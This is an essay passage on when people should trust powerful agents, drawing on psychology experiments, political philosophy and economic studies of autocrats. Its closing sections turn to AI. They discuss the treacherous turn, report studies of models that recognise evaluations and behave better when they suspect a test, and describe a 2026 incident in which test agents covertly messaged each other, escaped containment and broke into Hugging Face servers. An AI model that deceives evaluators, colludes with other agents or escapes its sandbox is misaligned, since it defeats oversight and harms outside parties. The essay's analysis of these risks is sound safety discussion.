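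If the gap is real, it need not be an error. Being cheated hurts, and it is reasonable to avoid that hurt. Refusing to be cheated may also discourage cheats, though one farmer's refusal would hardly deter a king. But the hurt should matter less as the stakes rise. If the farmer has 10 to gain and 90 to lose, and betrayal would feel like losing another 5, his threshold rises only from 0.9 to about 0.905. His choice also affects his neighbours. If he accepted a 40 per cent risk of a ruinous flood to avoid a 30 per cent risk of an equally ruinous tyrant, he would be sparing his own feelings to their detriment, unless they minded betrayal as much as he did.

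People can fear betrayal and still pay too little attention to what makes it likely. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2014) reports two experiments in which people deciding whether to trust concentrated on what they themselves might win or lose, and gave too little weight to how much the other person would gain by betraying them. A farmer who made this mistake would think hard about the border and his grain, but too little about what a king could do with a permanent army.

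### Trusting the people we depend on

In four experiments, Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2015), in *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange*, found that people with less power trusted more than people with more power did. This contradicts Hardin's account of trust, on which the weak should be wary of the strong because a powerful person can easily replace a partner and so has less reason to treat that partner well.

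*How Power Affects Our Faith in Others* (Reimann and Schilke, 2015) describes four experiments. In the first, people negotiated over a consignment of mobile phones, and the experimenters gave some of them more power by giving them a better alternative buyer. The powerful negotiators rated their partners as less trustworthy than the weak ones did. In the second, people played a trust game, and those who could switch partners sent less money than those who could not. In the other two, people imagined being a typist who could give a new client a free sample in the hope of getting more work. Those who imagined badly needing the client were more willing to give the sample.

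The researchers think that people who depend on someone want that person to be good, and that this wish affects what they believe. Eller College of Management's *More Power Means Less Trust* (2015) gives the example of a mother between homes. A rich landlord offers her a perfect flat and asks for a deposit before drawing up a lease. The more she needs the flat, the more frightening it is to think that he might be cheating her, so she has a motive to think well of him. The last experiment supports this explanation. Weak participants felt more hope and thought the client more benevolent, and this seemed to account for their greater trust. Their beliefs about the client's ability and integrity had no significant effect. Stanford News' *The less powerful are more generous with trust than the powerful* (2015) reports that the researchers think people form such beliefs even with little or no information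 to support them.

The experimenters measured hope but did not vary it, so they can't be sure that it caused the trust. Wu and Wilkes also pointed out that people with good alternatives have less need to trust anyone. A player who can switch partners may send less money without thinking worse of his current partner. This is a good objection to the trust game results, but it doesn't explain why powerful negotiators gave their partners lower ratings. Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2016), in *Power, whether situational or durable, decreases both relational and generalized trust*, stood by their conclusion.

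In *Relative power and interpersonal trust*, du Plessis, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran 24 studies with 10,531 participants. They concluded that both people in an unequal relationship trust each other less than equals do, because they see more conflict between their interests. In several of the studies, participants thought of someone at work whose power was greater than, less than or equal to their own. Those who thought of a superior usually reported less trust than those who thought of an equal.

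The online supplement to *Relative Power and Interpersonal Trust* also reports a close replication of the trust game in which some players could switch partners. With about 50 people in each condition, weak players did not trust significantly more than powerful ones, and they trusted slightly less on average. The replication may have been too small to detect an effect, or less realistic than the original.

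The two sets of results could both be right if equals trust each other most, the powerful trust least and the weak fall in between. But in several of the newer studies the weak and the powerful did not differ significantly, and in one the powerful reported more emotional trust than the weak. Studies of social class also disagree. *Lower social status predicts greater behavioral trust in social exchanges* reports that people of lower status trust more, and gives the same explanation as Schilke and colleagues. *The Relationship Between Social Class and Generalized Trust* (Qiang, Li and Han, 2021), which surveyed 480 Chinese adults, found that people of higher class trusted others more, apparently because they felt more in control of their lives.

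It is therefore unclear whether dependence makes people more trusting overall. But both teams found that a person's position affected how much they trusted, whatever their partner was like. So the farmer may feel that the king is good because he needs him to be, or feel suspicious because the king is so far above him.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who does not depend on the king would trust him 80 per cent of the time if he were good and 20 per cent of the time if he were bad. If this person started out 50 per cent sure that the king was good, noticing their own trust could make them 80 per cent sure. Now suppose that a farmer who needed the king would trust a good one just as often, but a bad one 60 per cent of the time. If the farmer also started out 50 per cent sure, noticing his own trust should raise his confidence only to about 57 per cent. He would learn more by asking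 a foreign merchant who had dealt with the king and had no reason to flatter him.

The farmer has only seen the king ride past, so his feeling of trust is weaker evidence than one that comes from long experience, as a wife's may after forty years of marriage.

A powerful agent's status may also affect how much people trust it. In three preregistered experiments, *Distrust as a form of inequality* found that people put more trust in high-status partners, even when they judged status only by appearance. Looking high-status is not a good reason to trust a powerful agent more, however. According to *Who Do I (Dis)Trust and Monitor for Ethical Misconduct?* (2023), people sent less money to partners with high power but low status because they disliked them, and were more likely to check whether these partners were cheating.

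Only 24 per cent of Americans said in 2014 that they trusted the federal government, which seems to conflict with the idea that the weak trust the strong. Reimann and Schilke suggested that people trust power holders who are close to them more than distant ones, but they had not tested this. Americans may also have been judging their government by what it had done.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

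The farmer also wants to know whether a good king would stay good with more power. The review *On power and its corrupting effects* cites studies in which power made people less cooperative, more likely to stereotype others and worse at taking another person's point of view.

Some of the best-known findings have failed to replicate. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to recall having power over someone, or someone having power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33 per cent drew the letter so that it looked correct to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The Many Labs 3 project repeated the experiment at twenty universities and online, and found no such difference.

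*Is participation in high-status culture a signal of trustworthiness?* describes four studies in which Paul Piff and colleagues found that people of lower status were more generous. Two preregistered replications in 2020 did not reproduce this result. In any case, the studies concerned social class, and a rich person may have no power over the people they deal with.

In two experiments by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), leaders decided how much real money they and their followers would earn, and could take more for themselves by leaving the group worse off. In the first, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers and when they had more ways of dividing the money. In the second, with 240 participants, leaders who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but over time their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This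 gives the farmer another reason not to rely too much on the letters the king wrote as a young man.

Other experiments suggest that power brings out existing differences between people. Serena Chen and colleagues (2001) seated students in either a professor's chair or a visitor's and let them divide tasks between themselves and another person. In the professor's chair, students who generally cared about other people's needs took on more of the long tasks, while those who thought of relationships as exchanges left more of these tasks to the other person.

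Both things can happen to the same ruler, who may begin by acting on his own values and slowly get used to acting for himself. Holding power may also make him reluctant to give it up. In *Incumbency, Generosity and the Valuation of Power* (Foster, Nagler and Thornton, 2021), people played a game in which one player decided how to divide some money, and could then buy or sell that role. People valued the role more if they already held it, though this was less true of those who had been generous in it. If kings are similar, a parliament that lends a king an army for a season should not assume that he will still want to return it on the agreed terms.

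### Why people suppose that the world is just

If people can think well of someone because they need to, they may think well of the universe for the same reason. In a 1966 experiment by Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons, 72 women students watched another student who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks. Some of the women could vote to end the shocks and have her rewarded instead. Others, who expected her to go on suffering, rated her character lower. Lerner concluded that people want to believe everyone gets what they deserve, so when they cannot help a victim they begin to think she deserves it. Job's friends similarly argued that he must have deserved his suffering.

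Aaron Kay and colleagues (2008) proposed that people who feel they lack control over their lives compensate by believing more strongly in a God or a government that keeps order. In one of their experiments, people who had recalled an event outside their control expressed more belief in a God who controls events. In 2018, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found no such effect. Americans who generally felt less in control did believe more in a controlling God, but this pattern did not appear among the Dutch.

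So people may believe in a moral order partly because they wish for one, though the experiments do not show how important such wishes are. To the extent that people believe for this reason, their conviction is not evidence that a moral order exists. Prescott drew the same conclusion about trust in the world.

Psychologists have also tried to measure trust in God directly. In *Trust in God* (2021), Hook, Van Tongeren and colleagues found only two research programmes on the subject. In David Rosmarin's questionnaire, people say whether they agree with statements such as "God is never ignorant of my concerns". Neal Krause's questionnaire has two items that mention trust and three about God's benevolence. Hook and colleagues object that these questions mostly measure what people believe about God and leave out whether they rely on him. A person could get a high score by repeating what her church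 teaches.

The bereaved woman might agree with every statement out of habit while no longer trusting her god, or doubt most of them and still pray. Krause also studied the expectation that God answers prayers when and how he thinks best. Krause and a colleague suggested that such expectations may be good for people's mental health because they are hard to disconfirm. Flew complained that believers' assurances about God's love were also hard to disconfirm.

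### Repairing trust

Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) compared how well apologies and denials restore trust. They showed people filmed interviews with an applicant for an accounting job who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. In some versions the applicant was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in others of filing it incorrectly on purpose. The applicant either apologised or denied responsibility. Apologising restored more trust when the accusation was about competence, while denial restored more when it was about integrity.

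A common explanation is that people judge failures of competence and failures of honesty differently. Someone who files one difficult tax return correctly has shown that he can do it, and a later mistake doesn't prove otherwise. But someone who steals once has shown that he is willing to steal, and honest behavior afterward is weak evidence against this, since a thief can be honest on most days. An apology for theft admits that willingness, which matters most to people deciding whether to trust him.

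If this is right, a king who loses a battle should admit his mistake, and a king accused of robbing the grain fund should deny it. But a guilty king would deny it too, so his subjects should not find the denial very reassuring and would do better to look at the accounts. Kim and colleagues also found that when evidence of guilt emerged later, people trusted the applicant more if he had apologised.

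### Exploiting cooperative machines

People may also be less trustworthy towards a machine than towards one another. In nine experiments, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021) had people play games such as the prisoner's dilemma with a partner whom the experimenters described as either a human or an AI system. The players expected the AI system to cooperate about as often as a person would, but they cooperated less with it and were more willing to take advantage of its cooperation.

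Karpus and colleagues reported in 2025 that people's willingness to exploit cooperative machines depends on where they live. Americans exploited the machines more than they exploited people, while Japanese participants treated the two about equally. The results show that people can readily expect good behaviour from a machine without feeling they owe it any in return. They don't show how people would treat a machine they depended on, because the machines in the study could neither punish cheating nor refuse to play again.

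### Small stakes and weak partners

The experimenters supplied nearly all the money in these experiments, and the sums were small. In the trust game in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, each player had three euros and could send them in steps of 50 cents. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players spent about half an hour on the task and earned about $13 on top of a show-up fee. A partner who returns a few dollars has therefore resisted very little temptation.

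Most of the players were also strangers to each other. *Trust in Context*, a 2026 experiment in China, starts from the idea that trust depends on both how close two people are and what one entrusts to the other. The farmer's case is unusual because the king is nearly a stranger and the farmer would be entrusting him with almost everything.

Even the powerful people in these experiments had very little power. A negotiator with another buyer can walk away from a deal, but cannot seize the other side's phones or stop them from leaving the room. It is hard to say how greater power would change the results. People with more to lose might examine the person they depend on more closely. They might also find it even harder to accept that he is bad, and so have a stronger motive to believe he is good.

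## Rulers and the record of unchecked power

Many rulers have had more power than any experimenter could give a volunteer, and most said they would use it for their subjects' good. Philosophers have long argued whether subjects should rely on a ruler's goodness or limit his power. More recently, economists have tried to measure how countries fare under unchecked rulers.

### Plato's guardians

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes an ideal city whose rulers, the guardians, answer to nobody. He worries that armed guardians might turn on the citizens, as badly trained sheepdogs may attack the sheep, so he wants the city to choose and educate them carefully. Teachers expose children to frightening things and tempting pleasures, and pick those who always hold to the belief that they must do what is best for the city. The most promising later study mathematics for ten years and philosophical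 argument for five. They then spend fifteen years in lesser offices, and at fifty the best begin to take turns ruling.

A patient imitator might pass all these tests. But Socrates also forbids the guardians to own land, houses or gold, so someone who wanted to get rich would have no reason to become a guardian. The rule is clever because it deters greedy people instead of relying on the tests to detect them. It would not keep out someone who wanted power for its own sake, or a sincere fanatic willing to live in a barracks in order to remake the city.

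In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that guardians must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees because it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guardian. Plato later seems to have thought that guardians do need one. In the *Laws*, the main speaker says that even a man who understood the common good would end up serving himself if he had absolute power and never had to account for what he did. He therefore wants rulers to obey the law.

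### Hobbes's sovereign and Locke's lions

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after years of civil war in England. He argued that without a power that everyone fears, people cannot even farm, because someone will take the harvest. They should therefore agree with one another to obey a sovereign. The sovereign makes no agreement with them, so he cannot break one, and they have no right to dismiss him.

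Hobbes admits that a sovereign may treat his subjects badly, but thinks this hardly matters compared with the miseries of civil war. In terms of Coleman's rule, Hobbes thinks the farmer would lose so much without a sovereign that he should support even a bad one. Hobbes adds that a king has some interest in his subjects' prosperity, since he can't be rich if they are all poor.

Hobbes also argued that only a stronger power can limit a sovereign, and that this power would then be unchecked. But a king who commands the army and a parliament that controls the money can limit each other without either being stronger overall. Hobbes blamed such divisions for the English Civil War. They can cause wars, but many countries have since divided power for generations without one.

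John Locke thought in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people would be foolish to give a ruler absolute power to escape from one another. They would be protecting themselves from polecats and foxes, but would "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He considered one man who commands a hundred thousand more dangerous than a hundred thousand men acting alone. Hobbes and Locke disagree partly about how bad things would be without a sovereign, so which of them the farmer should follow depends on what the enemy at the border would do to him.

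Locke compared government to a legal trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. He argued that rulers who use their power against the people's interests forfeit it, and that the people may then choose a new government. The people also judge whether their rulers have misused power, just as anyone who appoints a deputy may judge how well he has done. Locke did not expect constant rebellions, because people put up with a great deal before they rebel.

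Locke argued that people can trust a ruler and keep the right to withdraw that trust. That right may be of little use against a king with a standing army. Locke recognized this, and said that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, because once a tyrant is in place it may be too late to escape.

Locke also repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. Subjects let a good king go beyond the law because he does it for their benefit, and a worse king later cites his example to claim the same powers. If this is right, the farmer should be careful even if he knows that the king is good, because people more readily give a mild king powers that his heirs will keep.

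### Hume and Madison on designing for knaves

In a 1741 essay, Hume said that when people design a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who acts only from private interest. He knew that most people are not like this, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained that concern for reputation keeps most people honest in private life. In politics, a man who cheats for his party can count on its approval, so this concern restrains him less. A selfish majority can also control an assembly, however honest the other members are.

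The maxim is therefore advice about design, not an estimate of how many rulers are bad. Someone who fits a lock need not think that most passers-by are burglars. Likewise, the farmer can think his king is probably good and still want a constitution that would work under a sensible knave, who cheats only when it is safe.

James Madison, who helped draft the United States constitution, defended it in the *Federalist* essays of 1787 and 1788. He wrote that government would need no controls if angels governed, but since people govern, each branch must have the means and motive to resist the others. An ambitious president will try to take power from Congress, and ambitious members of Congress will try to stop him. This design relies on ambition, a fault that rulers probably have, so it does not depend on their being virtuous.

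But Madison did not think constraint was enough. He said a constitution should aim first to find rulers with the wisdom and virtue to pursue the common good, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. He thought republics needed more virtue from their citizens than other governments did. This seems right, because the officials who enforce a constraint have discretion. A judge's ruling against the president constrains him only if other officials carry it out.

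### The kindly master

Hume and Madison want checks because a ruler may be bad. Philip Pettit argues that subjects have a complaint even against a good ruler if nothing checks him. In *Republicanism* (1997), he discusses a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do what he likes, but only because his master lets him, so he has reason to keep his master in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination and holds that people who live under it are not free, even if the master never uses his power.

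Pettit later supported this view by extending a point of Isaiah Berlin's, that a prisoner does not become free by learning to want to stay in his cell. Pettit adds that the prisoner does not become free by charming the guard into leaving the door open either, because the guard still controls the door.

Matthew Kramer objects that power alone need not make anyone else less free. He imagines a gentle giant who could subdue everyone in the neighbourhood but only wants to live by himself. If the giant is certain to leave his neighbours alone, it is hard to say what freedom they have lost. But the giant did not choose his strength and does not govern anyone, whereas the king gives orders, hears petitions and could share his power. Pettit's complaint seems most convincing against someone who seeks or keeps unchecked power when he could accept a check.

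A farmer who says that the king may be bad has a different complaint from one who says that no king should be unchecked. Proof that the king was good would satisfy only the first farmer, because the second would still be living at another man's mercy. An effective check on the king's power could satisfy both. The second farmer can also reasonably trust the king, since he objects only to the king's unchecked position, and a good king might agree with him.

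Pettit argues that people can trust their rulers and still insist on checks, because vigilance concerns what people demand of their rulers and not what they think of them. A member of a club can be confident that the treasurer is honest and still insist on an annual audit, as she would with any treasurer. The audit is compatible with trust as long as it leaves the treasurer some discretion for the rest of the year, since someone who watches an agent's every move is no longer trusting it.

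Pettit is also wary of treating all officials as knaves, because harsh penalties can offend honest people and weaken their wish to do well. He would first select suitable people and support their good motives, and keep severe penalties for the few who cheat anyway. The economist Bruno Frey likewise argued in 1997 that a constitution for knaves may drive out civic virtue. This is a reason to design checks carefully, but a weaker reason to leave a king unchecked, since a few resentful officials can do less harm than one bad king.

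### Leaders who died in office

It is hard to measure how much a ruler's qualities matter, because the economy also affects who rules, and a slump can lead to a coup. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which might have economic causes. They compared economic growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, and tested whether the change was larger than usual for that country.

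"Do Leaders Matter?", a 2005 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares economic growth before and after leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. It estimates that replacing an average leader with one better than about five in six raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. For autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference. Among the autocrats, the effect was clear for nine who ruled without political parties but did not appear for fifteen who ruled with them. These groups are small, so the comparison is only suggestive.

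Growth was as likely to get worse as to get better, and the average change was close to zero, but some individual changes were large. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash. These results suggest that countries with unchecked rulers face larger possible gains and losses, but not that they do worse on average.

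Jones and Olken also tested Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt. If rulers get steadily worse, growth should improve more after a long-serving ruler dies than after a newer one does. They found no such pattern, but they might have missed it because they had so few deaths to study. A ruler can also become crueller without the economy shrinking.

### How often autocrats improve growth

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, looked at whether the good and bad results balance. Their main analysis covers 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They counted an autocrat as good for growth if his country grew significantly faster than average while he ruled, and as bad if it grew significantly more slowly. By luck alone, about 2.5 per cent of autocrats should fall into each group. In fact 3.3 per cent (about 22) were good for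 growth, which is not significantly more than luck would produce, and 6.8 per cent (about 45) were bad for it.

They then compared growth just before and just after these rulers took power. Growth fell sharply when the bad ones arrived, but the rise when the good ones arrived was not statistically significant. Rizio and Skali conclude that the good ones mostly inherited growth that was already under way. This is probably too strong. Their estimates suggest that growth rose by 3 to 6 percentage points a year when the good autocrats arrived, which would be enormous, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

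It may be impossible to tell which rulers were good for economic growth. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years since 1950, and could distinguish only about 45 of those contributions from zero. Luck and a country's other circumstances affect growth so much that the average growth rate under a leader is very weak evidence of the leader's own contribution. They found that assuming all leaders were equally good would produce smaller errors than judging each leader by that average.

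This is a problem for Rizio and Skali's main test, which relies on average growth in office. Some of the autocrats they count as bad may have ruled countries that would have grown slowly anyway. The imbalance remained when they allowed for each country's own trend, but that doesn't remove every difference between countries. And if economists with decades of data can rarely tell whether a ruler helped the economy, the farmer can learn little from ten good harvests about whether his king is even competent.

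The leader with the largest clear benefit to growth in Easterly and Pennings' estimates was Seretse Khama of Botswana, who governed with an elected parliament. Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a clear effect. Autocrats' abilities do seem to matter more, but growth in autocracies is also more erratic, which makes any one autocrat's effect harder to see.

### What constraints prevent

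Several researchers have compared rulers under stronger and weaker constraints. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 European monarchs from about 1000 to 1800, using ratings of the monarchs' intelligence and competence by the early twentieth-century historian Frederick Adams Woods. Woods might have rated kings as able because their countries did well, so Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to isolate differences in ability that didn't depend on how well the countries did. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing how this affected their children. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

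"History's Masters", a study of European monarchs, estimates that a substantially abler monarch (by one standard deviation) expanded his territory by about 16 per cent and the urban population he ruled by about 14 per cent. But where a parliament or similar body seriously limited the monarch, his ability made almost no difference. In England, abler monarchs did better before 1600 but not afterwards, as parliament grew stronger. This is evidence that constraints work, and that they limit able kings as well as foolish ones, which may have been better for the people those kings would otherwise have conquered.

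More recent autocracies show a similar difference. UChicago Harris' *Personalist Penalty* describes research by Christopher Blattman and colleagues on 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. Slower growth under autocracy occurred mainly in personalist regimes, where power centres on one ruler. Autocracies with structured parties, legislatures or military limits on the ruler grew about as fast as democracies. So a farmer who can't have a democracy may still gain a good deal if the king has to answer to a council of nobles.

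However, economic growth is a poor measure of a ruler's goodness. The economist Mancur Olson compared an autocrat who expects to stay in power to a bandit who settles in one place and lets his victims prosper so that he can take more from them later. Rizio and Skali admit that they cannot tell such a ruler from a benevolent one, but they argue that if autocrats who improve growth for any reason are rare, benevolent ones must be at least as rare. This follows only if benevolent rulers usually improve growth, and a well-meaning ruler may manage the economy badly.

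Growth figures also leave out some of the worst things that rulers do. According to Jones and Olken, China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong. That figure is disappointing, but it does not reflect the deaths of tens of millions of people who starved after the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to transform farming and industry. Mao may have sincerely wanted to make China prosperous, but local officials were afraid to report bad harvests, and nobody could make him stop. Amartya Sen has argued that no country with regular elections and a fairly free press has had a major famine, because a government that faces critics and voters has to respond. If Sen is right, checks protect people from a ruler's mistakes as well as from his bad intentions.

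### Promises that a ruler can break

The king may promise to use his new powers only during the war. Hobbes explained that such a promise is worth little if the king makes the law, because "he that is bound to himself only is not bound" and can release himself whenever he likes.

Unchecked power can hurt the king too. Suppose he needs to borrow 100 from the merchants for a war, and the money would be worth 150 to him. He would gladly agree to repay 110. But once he has spent the money, he would save 110 by refusing to repay, and no court could force him. If the merchants expect this, they won't lend, and he loses the 40 he would have gained. A good king would repay, but the merchants may not be able to tell that he is good. He therefore has a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to want a court that could make him pay.

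The need to borrow again may keep a king honest for a while, but it works less well in a desperate war, when he cares more about surviving this year than about his credit in ten years. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England solved this problem after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had forced their subjects to lend, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payments on much of his debt. After 1688, the king needed parliament's consent to raise taxes, judges became more independent, and everyone knew that parliament had recently replaced a king. Lenders responded quickly, and government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s.

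Critics have questioned the timing and the cause. Gregory Clark found no sign in the returns on land and other private assets that property became safer in 1688, and thought it had been fairly safe for at least a century. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and rose during wars. David Stasavage argued that lenders did best when the Whig party, which included many of them, controlled parliament. These criticisms weaken the claim that a new constitution quickly made the government's promises credible, but not the reasoning about why an unchecked king finds it hard to borrow.

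Stasavage's point also matters for the farmer, because parliament could break promises too. It kept its promises to lenders partly because lenders had power in parliament. People without such power did less well. In 1698 parliament opened the slave trade to independent merchants, and the historian William Pettigrew has argued that limits on the king's control of the trade helped the trade expand. A check on the king protects the farmer only if the people who operate it care about farmers or need their support.

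In an emergency, the Roman republic could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave up their powers on time, as far as we know. In 82 BCE Sulla, who had captured Rome with his own army, became dictator without a time limit. He eventually resigned, but in 44 BCE Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The six-month rule had worked while soldiers were loyal to the republic, and became much weaker once they were loyal to their general. So before the farmer accepts a promise that the new powers will end with the war, he should ask whom the army would obey if the king tried to keep them.

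### Agents unlike human rulers

The record covers only human rulers, and even the most powerful of them needed help. Hume observed that a sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals, but only if he won over his soldiers. A ruler's soldiers may refuse to fire, and his tax collectors may stop collecting. An agent that needed nobody's help would not face these limits, so the history of tyrants may understate what it could do.

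Human rulers also die, and many people have outlived a tyrant. The autocrats in Rizio and Skali's data held power for about nine years on average. People could not outlive a god, or a machine that its owners kept repairing, but such an agent might lack the greed, vanity and fear of assassins that made many kings cruel. The finding that 6.8 per cent of autocrats were bad for growth is therefore no guide to how often a god or a machine would be bad.

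The arguments about domination and commitment depend less on human nature. Pettit's complaint applies to anyone at the mercy of an unchecked agent, human or not, and nobody can enforce a promise against an agent that no one can resist. The people who build an AI system can at least shape and test it before giving it power, much as Plato's teachers do with the young guardians, though an AI that only imitates goodness might also pass the tests.

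## AI systems and the limits of good behaviour as evidence

People who test an AI system before giving it power learn how it behaves during the tests. Whether this evidence could justify trusting the system depends partly on whether anyone can trust a machine at all, or only rely on it as a cook relies on an oven.

### Trust or only reliance

Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them. In his view, these systems have no feelings towards the people who use them, so they have no goodwill, and nobody can hold them responsible for what they do. Ryan also thought that talk of trusting them draws attention away from the companies that build them.

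This is a good argument if trust requires goodwill, as Baier thought, or a readiness to hold the other party responsible, as Holton thought. It is weaker on Hawley's account, on which trust depends only on whether an agent keeps its commitments, whatever its motives. It is unclear whether an AI system can commit itself to anything, but it wouldn't obviously need feelings to do so. Some systems do have discretion in the ordinary sense, since a user may set a task and leave the system to work out the steps over several hours. If the system wiped her files, she might be wrong to feel betrayed. But she would still have needed some reason to expect that it wouldn't, and what counts as a good reason doesn't depend on whether we call her attitude trust or reliance.

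The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that people use words connected with trust in two main ways. Performance trust is confidence that someone or something is capable and reliable, and moral trust is confidence that they are sincere and ethical. People mostly want capability and reliability from machines. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) shows why this may not be enough. A weapons system might find enemy vehicles and hit them every time without checking for civilians nearby. Another might strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians are at risk. A single score for trustworthiness would hide the fact that the first system deserves more performance trust and the second more moral trust.

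Wood suggests that soldiers and doctors should begin by treating such systems somewhat like working dogs. A handler learns what her dog will and won't do, and she remains responsible for it, which partly answers Ryan's worry about responsibility. Plato worried about sheepdogs that turn on the sheep. A handler can hold her dog back, so the comparison offers little help with an AI system that is too powerful for anyone to restrain.

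### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that the first machine far more intelligent than people might be able to take control of the world. It could have almost any goal, since intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness, and most goals would give it a reason to collect resources that people need. Bostrom argued that its makers couldn't make sure it was safe by testing it for a long time in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. A bad machine clever enough to understand the tests would behave like a good one until nobody could stop it. He called this the treacherous turn. Such a machine might accept its own destruction, he wrote, if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals.

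In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher points out that Bostrom's reply resembles skeptical theism. Skeptical theists won't infer that an evil is pointless just because it looks pointless, and Bostrom likewise won't infer that a machine is good just because it looks good. Both appeal to a mind that may have plans we can't follow. Danaher looked for an amount of good conduct that would satisfy Bostrom and couldn't clearly find one.

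Critics of skeptical theism say that its doubts lead to others, such as whether God tells the truth, and Danaher thinks that Bostrom's doubts about AI may do the same. If a clever machine could hide how clever it was, a dangerous one might already exist. Danaher's examples, from 2015, were Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-winning program Watson. He describes two ways to respond. One is to dismiss the suspicion as absurd and go back to careful testing, on the ground that Bostrom has only revived Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is to accept the suspicion and stop all research on AI. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he says that suspicion is easier to defend about a machine than about God. God is supposed to have made everything, so everything we see is some evidence about him, whereas we see a machine under test only in surroundings that we have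 built.

The comparison with Hume doesn't seem right, because a bad machine under test might gain its freedom by appearing reliable, while the sun has nothing to gain. So we can doubt the machine's record without doubting records in general. And we can dismiss the fear about Watson without relying on its conduct, because we have good evidence that it couldn't plan anything.

The treacherous turn alone doesn't justify stopping all research. If a machine's good conduct is no evidence of whether it is good, then observing that conduct should leave our confidence unchanged, and we need another argument to show that our confidence should have been low to begin with. Doubt may still be enough to justify stopping if the possible harm is very large, but that justification depends mostly on the size of the harm.

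People can also learn about an AI system in ways that don't depend on its conduct. They can copy it and study what happens inside it while it produces an answer, which they can't do with a god or a king. Many systems also write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other programs can read this "chain of thought". Such evidence might reassure someone whom no good behaviour could, and skeptical theists have nothing comparable to offer people who doubt God.

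Bostrom expected this reply. He thought a clever enough machine would realise that people might be reading its thoughts and would adjust them. He allowed that there might be a brief gap between when the machine first thought of deceiving people and when it hid the thought. In practice the gap could be long, because a machine would presumably deceive people badly before it learned to do it well.

### Models that recognise tests

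AI models can already distinguish tests from real use without the level of intelligence Bostrom described. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had several models classify 1,000 records of conversations and tasks as tests or real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

A model's ability to notice tests matters more if noticing one changes how it behaves. In the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also said more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that it misbehaved less when it thought it was being tested.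 Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

Anthropic found something similar when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated tester. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity inside the model connected with this suspicion, it behaved worse in some cases. Nobody could get this kind of evidence about a god, and here it made the model's good record slightly less reassuring.

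These results don't show that either model had hidden aims. Most people drive more carefully during a driving test, and few of them do so to hide harmful intentions. But whatever their reasons, the extra care makes the test a less reliable guide to how they normally drive. Later models are generally more capable, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to be worse at spotting tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

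In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and relied on a closed environment to contain the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave one another messages and then reached the internet.

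The research organisation METR investigated with Redwood Research. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

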